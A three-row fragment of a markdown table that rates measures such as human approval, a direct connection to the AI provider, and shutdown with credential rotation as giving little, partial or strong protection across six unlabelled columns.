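| Human approval | Little | Little | Little | Partial | Partial | Partial |
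| Direct connection to the AI provider | Little | Little | Little | Little | Strong | Little |
| Shutdown and credential rotation | Little | Partial | Little | Partial | Partial | Partial |
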